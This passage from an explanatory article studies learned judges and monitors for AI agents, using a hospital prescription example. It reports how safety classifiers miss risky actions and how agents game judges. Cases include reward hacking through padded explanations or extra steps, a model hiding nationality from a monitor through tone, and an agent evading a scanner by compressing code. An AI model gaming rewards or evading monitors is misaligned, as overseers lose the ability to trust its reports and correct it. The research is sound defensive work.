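| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first flagged, so it can remove alarms but not add any. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms but let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

With 10,000 cases, the false-alarm rate is fairly certain, at between 0.3% and 0.5%. The miss rate is less certain because it is based on about nine misses out of 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 30%. Anthropic found those 52 actions in sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed, which adds further uncertainty.

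In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness using matched pairs, where their models did worst when the deciding fact concerned scope or consent.

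### What the classifier receives

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. Anthropic reports that adding both made the classifier worse at handling overeager actions. A version that read only the tool calls had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

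This design suits coding better than it would suit the hospital. Sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever the agent has just read. But the kidney test is the result of a tool call, which the classifier would not see, so it would give the same verdict on the usual dose whether the test was normal or not. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action when it lacks context about the user's environment.

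Anthropic has since added some of that context. When a command could discard unsaved work, for example, the classifier now receives a list of what has changed. A hospital could likewise give its judge the latest lab results.

### The comparison with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

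This is good evidence that auto mode is safer than habitual clicking, but weak evidence about a pharmacist who reviews a few flagged prescriptions a day. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a language model.

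Anthropic built both the agent and the classifier, ran or commissioned all of these tests, and decided what to publish. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its evaluation as the first independent one. It used 128 requests for system-administration tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope or the risk is not. The miss rate was 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, partly because many of the risky changes were edits to files in the project folder, which never reach the classifier. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the test predates Anthropic's later improvements, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, but it does show how much a miss rate depends on which cases are counted.

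### Base rates and long runs

Neither error rate gives the chance that a blocked action is really bad. This also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all actions that are bad. With miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{\pi (1 - m)}{\pi (1 - m) + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

The table applies auto mode's published rates, $m = 17\%$ and $f = 0.4\%$, to 10,000 actions.

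| Bad actions | False alarms | Bad actions caught | Blocked actions that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 830 | 96% |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 17% |
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 2% |

With ten bad actions in 10,000, five of every six alarms are false. At one in 10,000, the rate assumed earlier for dangerous renewals, staff would see about 48 false alarms for every real one and might start approving flagged actions by habit. Benchmarks for guard models contain a much higher share of unsafe cases, so the models' alarms look more reliable in testing than they would be in use.

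Many false alarms can be worth accepting if they help prevent a serious error. With ten bad actions, the first stage alone would catch about one more than both stages together, but it would also raise roughly 810 more false alarms. If a pharmacist needed a minute to dismiss each one, the hospital would spend about 13.5 hours of staff time to prevent one error. That could be reasonable if the error were an overdose, though it would be absurd for a misplaced file.

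Small error rates also add up over a run. If an agent takes 200 appropriate actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.996^{200}$, or 55%. Auto mode lets the agent continue after a block, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. But a dangerous action may also get through on a retry. If a blocked agent tries three versions of a dangerous action, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 43%. A limit on error is therefore more useful if it covers the whole run rather than a single action.

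### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues offer a limit of this kind. Their method, E-valuator, which first appeared in December 2025, takes the scores from any existing judge and decides after each step whether to raise an alarm. It needs a set of finished runs with the judge's scores $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ and a label for whether each run succeeded. Developers divide these runs at random into two halves and proceed as follows:

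1. On the first half, they train a simple statistical model for each step $t$. It takes all the scores so far and estimates the chance of success, $g_t$.
2. They convert this estimate into a density ratio, which measures how much more typical the scores are of failing runs than of successful ones. If $\pi_1$ is the overall share of successes, the ratio is

$$M_t = \frac{1 - g_t}{g_t} \times \frac{\pi_1}{1 - \pi_1}.$$

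3. On the second half, they take only the successful runs and record the highest ratio that each one reached, its peak.
4. They set the threshold $c$ near the top of these peaks. With 200 successful runs and the usual 5% limits, $c$ is the 196th peak in ascending order.
5. When the agent works on a new task, the system raises an alarm as soon as $M_t$ exceeds $c$.

Suppose 80% of runs succeed, and a run's scores so far suggest a 50% chance of success. The ratio is $1 \times 4 = 4$, so scores like these are four times as common among failing runs as among successful ones. If half of all runs failed, the same 50% chance would give a ratio of 1, meaning such scores would be equally common in both groups.

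Using peaks solves the problem of repeated checking, because a run sets off an alarm at some step exactly when its peak exceeds the threshold. Limiting the share of successful runs whose peaks exceed the threshold therefore limits false alarms over the whole run. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the calibration data produce a threshold at which no more than a share $\alpha$ of successful runs ever set off an alarm.

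The method needs the second half of the data because developers have to estimate the density ratio. If they had the exact ratio, they could set the threshold at $1/\alpha$ without that data. Along a successful run, an exact ratio starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A threshold of 20, for example, would keep false alarms to at most 5%. In the experiments, a variant of this shortcut sometimes exceeded the false-alarm limit.

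Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. The table shows results on HotpotQA, where an agent looks up facts to answer questions, with false alarms limited to 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw scores, threshold from calibration data | 12% | 36% |
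| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six sets, at every setting tested. Calibrating the raw scores and using the limit as the threshold did not reliably achieve this. Stopping failing runs early also saved computation. On the MATH problems, the agent with E-valuator kept 86% of its original accuracy while generating 84% as much text.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so how many failing runs the method catches still depends on the judge. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, so it no longer holds if the hospital changes the agent, trains the agent on the judge's scores or begins treating different patients. The experiments scored each step after it had run, so to stop a prescription in time, the hospital would need calibration data with scores from before each action.

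### How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

A safety-critical system needs a limit on misses more than one on false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can get one by swapping the roles of successful and failing runs. The threshold then comes from labelled failures, and the number required is

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log (1 - \alpha)}.$$

The formula is the same for both kinds of error. With 59 cases, there is less than a 5% chance that all of them fall below the top 5% of peaks, so the highest peak is a safe threshold at 95% confidence. With 58, that chance is slightly above 5%, so even the highest peak falls short of 95% confidence. The table gives the minimum number of cases needed for that confidence level.

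| Limit on the error rate | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To limit false alarms to 5%, a hospital needs 59 labelled successful runs, which it could collect in a few days. To limit misses to 0.1%, it needs 2,995 labelled failures. If one renewal in 10,000 is dangerous, finding that many means reviewing about 30 million renewals. These cases only set the threshold, and training the density ratio requires more labelled cases. With too few failures, the swapped test never clears a run, so every run goes to a person. The hospital could add invented failures to reach 2,995, but the guarantee would then cover failures like the invented ones, not necessarily real ones.

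The same arithmetic limits what a perfect test result can show. If auto mode had caught all 52 overeager actions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still have been 5.6%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode succeeded against any of three Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on each model's failure rate is 0.4%. But the test used 72 scenarios, each tried ten times, and if repeated attempts at a scenario tend to have the same result, the limit is closer to 4%.

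Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what one can conclude from software that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. If the failure rate is constant and the tester starts with no opinion about it, the chance of a further time $t$ without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

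After 10,000 renewals without harm, the chance of another 10,000 without harm is only one half. For a 99% chance of a million harmless renewals, the hospital would first have to observe 99 million harmless ones. A common requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, and no test can last that long. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty of testing for such low failure rates.

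A tester with good reasons to expect reliability can start from a more favourable opinion. But Littlewood and Strigini show that when the reliability target is far beyond the length of the test, nearly all of the final confidence comes from that initial opinion. Engineers can often justify such an opinion about a bridge, because a bridge that holds a heavy load will also hold a lighter one. Software has no such continuity, since it can fail on one combination of inputs and work on all similar ones. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so retraining a judge after a miss removes much of the confidence gained from earlier testing.

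A judge can still be worth using before anyone can prove it almost perfect. Littlewood and Strigini observe that where people fail often, as in some surgery, a moderately dependable machine can reduce the risk. A hospital can also measure moderate reliability. It could establish within a reasonable time that a judge catches more errors than its present procedure does, but not that the judge misses fewer than one in 1,000.

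### Bounding the probability of harm

A guard could predict what might go wrong instead of counting failures. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guard that assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works, based on the data so far. Averaging the theories' predictions can hide a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts, so the guard uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

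Suppose the hospital's limit is a 1% chance of serious harm, and the guard has three theories about the patient after the abnormal kidney test:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm at the usual dose |
|---|---|---|
| The patient clears the drug almost normally | 90% | 0.1% |
| The patient clears it slowly | 8% | 2% |
| The patient clears it slowly and takes a second, unrecorded drug | 2% | 30% |

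The average chance of harm is 0.85%, which is within the limit. The cautious guard first selects the plausible theories. One of the paper's rules keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to E-valuator's.) At $\alpha = 0.05$, the guard keeps the first two theories, uses the worse of their two forecasts, 2%, and blocks the dose. At 0.01, it keeps all three and uses 30%. At 0.1, it keeps only the first and allows the dose.

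Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $D$ the data so far and $I^\alpha$ the plausible theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid h_t, a_t, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid h_t, a_t, \tau, D)$$

at every step, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the probability that the guard gave the true theory before it had any data. The true theory therefore has to be among those the guard started with. If it started with a probability of one in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00005. The guard then takes so many far-fetched theories seriously that it may block almost everything.

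In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The guard rejected nearly every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, but when $\alpha$ was close to 1 it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guard did about as well as one that averaged the theories.

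The experiment also included a guard that was given the true chance of harm. Even this guard allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with a risk of up to 10%, because 25 actions at 10% each carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. To keep the risk of a 200-action run below 1%, a hospital would have to keep the average risk per action to about 0.005%.

Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems that prevent such a guard from being used in practice: how to compute the probabilities efficiently for realistic theories, how to keep the guard from being overcautious, and how to turn a written description of harm into something with a probability. A neural network that estimated the bound would also make mistakes, which the agent might learn to exploit. Harm may also be recorded wrongly in the data. As long as a hospital records every injury, "the patient was harmed" and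 "somebody recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which of the two the guard is predicting.

### What a second judge adds

Adding a second judge can reduce misses, but judges tend to fail on the same cases. If two judges each missed 17% of bad actions and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only $0.17^2$, or 2.9%, of those actions. When their mistakes overlap, both miss more. Littlewood and Strigini explain why even two programs built by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. If one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

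Suppose 80% of bad actions are easy to recognise, and each judge misses 5% of these. The other 20% are hard, and each judge misses 65% of them. Each judge's overall miss rate is still 17%, but the share that both miss is

$$0.8 \times 0.05^2 + 0.2 \times 0.65^2 = 0.0865.$$

The second judge halves the misses instead of cutting them to a sixth, even though neither judge influences the other. If each judge misses a share $m$ of bad actions and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is $m^2 + \rho\, m (1 - m)$. The lower the miss rate, the larger the factor by which a given correlation increases the share that both miss. With a 1% miss rate and a correlation of 0.1, both judges miss about 0.11% of bad actions, eleven times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

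Language models' mistakes are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. According to that paper's summary, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These figures can't replace $\rho$ in the formula, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and two judges that both miss a bad action always give the same verdict.

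The correlation also affects how a judge scores the agent. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If an agent overlooks the kidney test because it is buried in a long record, a judge built on a similar model may overlook it too. A miss rate measured on planted errors could therefore understate how often the judge misses the agent's own errors. Switching to another company's model may not help much. Once the researchers had accounted for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed in their mistakes only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies.

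Adding models and taking a majority vote can reduce accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about one question in seven. A safety system could instead block an action whenever any judge objects, much as Bengio and colleagues' cautious guard does with its theories. If each of 15 judges independently raised false alarms on 0.4% of appropriate actions, this rule would block 5.8% of them.

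People can also miss the same cases as models. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of these, but they refused only 6. Blocking every command that either auto mode or a tester refused would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

A second check is more useful if it uses different information or a different method. A program that takes the kidney result directly from the laboratory system and compares the dose with a published table doesn't have to find the result in a long history. It will have its own faults, such as an outdated table, but there is little reason to expect it to fail on the same prescriptions as a language model.

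## What happens when an agent is trained or selected by the judge

Developers usually measure a judge's error rates on actions the agent proposed without any influence from the judge. Once the judge picks among candidates, or its scores are used to train the agent, the actions that go ahead are the ones the judge scored highest, so they are no longer a fair sample. An action can score high because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

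### Choosing the best of N

Suppose that 90% of the actions the hospital's agent proposes are appropriate and that the judge scores them 0.90. Another 9% are plainly inappropriate and score 0.20. The last 1% are inappropriate but look excellent, and score 0.99. An example is a renewal where the agent has written a tidy but false note that the dose takes the kidney test into account. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge is right about 99% of the proposals. The table shows what happens if the agent proposes several actions independently and carries out the one with the highest score.

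| Candidates | Average score of the chosen action | Chance that it is inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 0.94 | 47.4% |

A second candidate helps a lot because the judge rejects most of the obvious mistakes. More candidates after that mainly give the rare overrated action more chances to appear, and the judge picks it whenever it does. The average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would think the agent was getting safer. Using the same judge to block actions wouldn't help, because a threshold high enough to block the overrated action, which scores 0.99, would also block all the good ones.

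Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times and changes the agent so that the kind of action the judge scores highest becomes common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model that predicts accurately on the responses it learned from may not behave well on the responses that the optimised model produces.

Some errors do less damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a judge whose score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true quality rises with the score, but only by the fraction

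$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent gain from selection is real, and selection never makes true quality worse. True quality can fall only if the judge makes its worst errors among the highest scores, as in the table.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

Measuring true quality throughout a long training run would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead of people. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as true quality, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the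 results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far it had moved the language model from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the optimised one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which is zero if the two models give every response $y$ the same probability. For best-of-N it equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two curves fitted the gain in true quality:

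$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-N curve peaks at half the distance at which the gain falls back to zero, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37% of that distance. The smaller reward model's own score kept rising, so the peak was not visible in it.

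Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that have no separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning curve also fits their results.

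A hospital can't use the curves to decide when to stop training, because fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires knowing the true quality. The experiments also used another reward model as the truth, so they don't account for any difference between that model's labels and what people really want. The language models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

Retraining the judge on the agent's latest outputs should help. If developers cover the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and retrain before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies. The language model trained against it apologised more and more until training collapsed. The paper proposes continually updating the reward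 model as the language model changes. A hospital that did this with human labels would need more of the pharmacists' time at every stage.

### How models exploit step scores

Scoring each step doesn't prevent reward hacking, as AgentPRM's falling success rate showed. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports three tricks that models learned when trained on process rewards in mathematics. Some added a different problem to their answer, and the reward model gave that problem a perfect score. Where the reward included the share of correct steps, models divided simple operations into many tiny steps. If one step in four is wrong, the share is 75%, but splitting each correct step into three raises it to 90%. Other models put the whole solution into a single step, so one correct step earned a perfect score.

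*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained a model on the product of a PRM's step scores, without checking the answers. On hard problems, the process score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. Wrong answers with high scores tended to be longer than those with low scores, and certain stock words kept recurring in them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 10.0% over six sets of mathematics problems after this training, compared with 24.8% after training on correct answers alone. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.9% and 42.0%, so the harm from training on the same PRM can vary greatly between models.

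### An experiment with an exact measure of quality

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can compute true quality. A list of rules determines whether an agent's tool call is allowed or blocked, based on ten facts such as the tool, the user's role and whether a message contains passwords. The program computes the decision for all 124,416 combinations of these facts. A language model receives the rules, one situation and the decision for it, and explains that decision in two to four sentences. Although the model learns to explain decisions rather than take actions, a flawed judge can distort its training in the same way it can distort an agent's.

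A good explanation cites the facts that produced the decision and no others. Let $P$ be the share of the cited facts that matter. Let $R$ be the share of the needed facts that the explanation cites, where the needed facts are a minimal sufficient reason, a smallest set that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the true quality is

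$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

An explanation that cites eight facts, including the three that matter, has $P = 3/8$ and $R = 1$, so its quality is 0.55.

The researchers built seven kinds of judge, each with one flaw. Before training, they tested how often each judge preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model against each judge. At each of 150 steps, the model wrote eight explanations, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The starting quality was 0.731, measured on 96 decisions under rules held out of training. Where the table gives two final figures, they come from two runs.

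| Judge | Pairs ranked wrongly | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 45% | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited facts are enough to fix the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks for the needed facts and ignores extra ones | 19% | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of facts as cited or not cited | 8% | 0.821 |
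| Misreads 15% | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | 35% | 0.641 |
| Can't tell certain related facts apart | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited facts | 9% | 0.865 |

The judge that checked whether the cited facts were enough produced the clearest reward hacking. In the first run, the average score it gave reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, because a list of nearly all the facts is certain to include enough of them. In one late example, its explanation of a blocked email cited eight facts, five of which made no difference. The explanations cited more facts in slightly fewer words, so a length check would have missed the change.

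The judge that looked only for the right decision failed because the model nearly always stated the decision correctly. All eight explanations usually got the same score, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from. Random errors in reading the citations didn't produce padding, but at rates of 15% or more they left the model worse than it had started.

The outdated policy did no harm in training, although it would be a poor way to decide which tool calls to allow or block. In one of the rule lists, removing the most influential rule changes the decision in 10.1% of the 124,416 situations, and an agent that used the shortened list would get all of those wrong. But training depends mainly on which explanations score higher than others, and a judge with one rule missing still ranked most pairs of explanations correctly.

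The language-model judge also did no measurable harm, although the researchers had informally expected it to. This is weak evidence for using language models as judges in general, because the model only identified which facts an explanation cited, and the program compared those facts with the exact answer. There was also only one training run.

To predict the damage, Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied the share of wrongly ranked pairs, $s$, by the share of steps that gave a training signal, $u$:

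$$\text{loss of true quality} \approx \beta s u.$$

The loss is relative to training with the exact judge. In these runs, $\beta$ was 1.81 for judges that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for judges that underrated them. The model can learn to exploit a judge that overrates something easy for it to do, whereas underrating good work mostly makes training less effective.

These effects were smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and hardware. The two values of $\beta$ fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The judge that rewarded padding still lowered quality in all ten repeat comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The researchers could not explain the difference. They used only one training method, trained no model larger than four billion parameters, and relied on a program rather than people to identify the cited facts.

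They also tested the models on explaining five real access policies, from software for cloud services and similar systems. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly everything, yet it had the highest average $F_1$ of the six models. Its lead was too small to be meaningful, but the padding didn't show in the average. A hospital should therefore track how many irrelevant facts an explanation cites as well as its overall score.

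### Testing the judge before training

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring how often a judge ranks pairs wrongly, and whether it overrates or underrates on average, before training against it. This testing needs no agent and takes few resources compared with a failed training run. For the hospital, a pharmacist could write pairs of actions where one is clearly better.

But such a test finds only the flaws its cases can expose. The researchers caught the padding problem because they had included explanations that cited every fact. A hospital that never included a false note about a kidney test wouldn't learn that its judge would accept one. The result can help the hospital choose between judges, but since $\beta$ didn't carry over, the result can't show how much damage the chosen judge will do.

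### Approval without outcomes

Some reward hacks take several steps. Suppose the hospital's agent writes "kidney function checked" in the record without checking it, and the judge later treats this note as proof that the renewal is safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the false note, so the agent learns to write more such notes.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the current reward plus all expected later rewards. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead maximizes

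$$r(h_t, a_t) + r^A(h_t, a_t),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to be useful. The false note would earn only the approval it got when the agent wrote it, however much it helped later.

One of their experiments used invented loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided the penalties but still conveyed nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh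 applicant's identical ones, then rejected the English applicant. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The monitor may not have caused the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

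MONA stopped working when the approval came from outcomes. When a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision and the result was used as the approval score, the hidden signals returned. This rules out step labels from rollouts, including those of Math-Shepherd and AgentPRM, because they also come from outcomes. Labels from people who judge a step without seeing how it turned out would still be suitable.

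The method can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, so an overseer who is fooled by the note will still reward the note. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, much as Christiano's approval-directed agents do. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and advised closer monitoring instead. Their tests with language models had only two steps, and their longer tests took place in a simple grid world.

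### Letting an outcome check decide first

In mathematics, a program can usually check whether an answer is right. In VeriGate, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If some are right and some wrong, the check can distinguish them, and it alone determines the reward. If all eight are wrong, the PRM's step scores determine the reward instead. If all eight are right, the model gets no reward signal from that problem.

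When the PRM takes over, each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same attempt. Training compares this total with the average for all steps in the eight attempts, so a trick that raised every total equally would have no benefit. But training can still reward padding, because extra steps with positive scores raise the totals of the steps before them.

The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over the six sets of problems.

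| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome check only | 24.8% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores | 10.0% |
| The same product, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards without the outcome check | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the protection comes from giving the outcome check priority, which raised the accuracy of the simple product from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate beat the outcome check alone by only 3.0 points for this model and 1.6 for the larger one. Agrawal and colleagues report about a 20% improvement for the smaller model, but that figure averages relative gains, and most of it comes from one set of problems.

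The hospital has no comparable check. If all eight renewals ignore the kidney test and no patient suffers visible harm, a check for visible harm would pass them all and the PRM would never be used. VeriGate protects against a bad PRM only to the extent that the outcome check measures what people care about, and its experiments cover only mathematics.

### A separate judge for blocking

Training an agent against a safety monitor can make harmful behaviour harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to earn money by sending malicious emails. A scanner might catch the code in them, but if training also penalised the agent for setting off the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Using the judge only to block actions, and not in training, removes this incentive.

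VeriGate's experiments show how a separate judge can help. Agrawal and colleagues scored their models' solutions with both the PRM used in training and Math-Shepherd, which they had kept out of training.

| Training | Score from the training PRM | Score from Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the product of the PRM's scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| With VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

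The training PRM rated the first model far above the second, although both had similarly low accuracy. Scores from Math-Shepherd showed that the first model's rating was inflated, even though Math-Shepherd is the weaker PRM.

The separate judge needs different training data, since Choudhury's additional reward models all missed the agent's decline. Ideally, it should also use a different method, because language models make many of the same mistakes.

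An agent can learn to get past a judge that blocks its actions during training, even if the judge's scores are left out of the reward. The Road Runner agent found a gap in its Blocker because the actions that got through earned points. A hospital that wants protection during training should use one blocker then and keep another for live use, which means building and maintaining at least two judges, each with its own labels.

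Developers can also make the second judge's scores less reliable by using them to choose between versions of the agent. If they train 16 versions and release the one this judge scores highest, they have done best-of-16 selection, and the winner may be the version whose mistakes the judge misses most often. The hospital would need pharmacists to check a fresh sample of the chosen agent's actions, including ones the judge approved.

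## Whether a score or a judge's reasons explain the action

After an incident, someone at the hospital will want to know why the agent did what it did. That question has at least three meanings, and a learned judge helps with some of them much more than others. The judge can supply a score and often a few sentences of reasons (a rationale), which staff may be tempted to file as the answer to the whole question.

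### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose the kidney test is abnormal and the agent asks the doctor before renewing the prescription. Someone might want to know:

- Why the agent asked. The test result may have prompted it. But the agent may also message the doctor before every renewal, in which case the test made no difference.
- Whether asking was justified. It was, because the usual dose is unsafe and only a doctor may change it. This holds whatever made the agent ask.
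- Why the judge gave the action a high score. The judge may have used the test result, or it may score every message to a doctor highly.

Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, and let $h'$ be the same history with a normal test. The effect of the test result on the agent and its effect on the judge are then

$$\pi(a \mid h) - \pi(a \mid h') \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(h, a) - R(h', a).$$

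These two differences describe separate systems, and one can be large while the other is zero. Neither shows whether the action was justified, which depends on pharmacology and the hospital's rules.

Mixing up the three can do harm later. If the agent asks out of habit, a developer who tells it to send fewer messages may stop it from asking at all. A developer who had read "asked because of the abnormal kidney test" in the file would have had no reason to expect this.

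### What a judge can offer

Now suppose the agent has fetched the abnormal test but goes ahead with the usual dose. A judge scores each step as follows (all scores in this example are invented):

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Open the record | 0.97 |
| Look up the usual dose | 0.96 |
| Fetch the kidney test | 0.98 |
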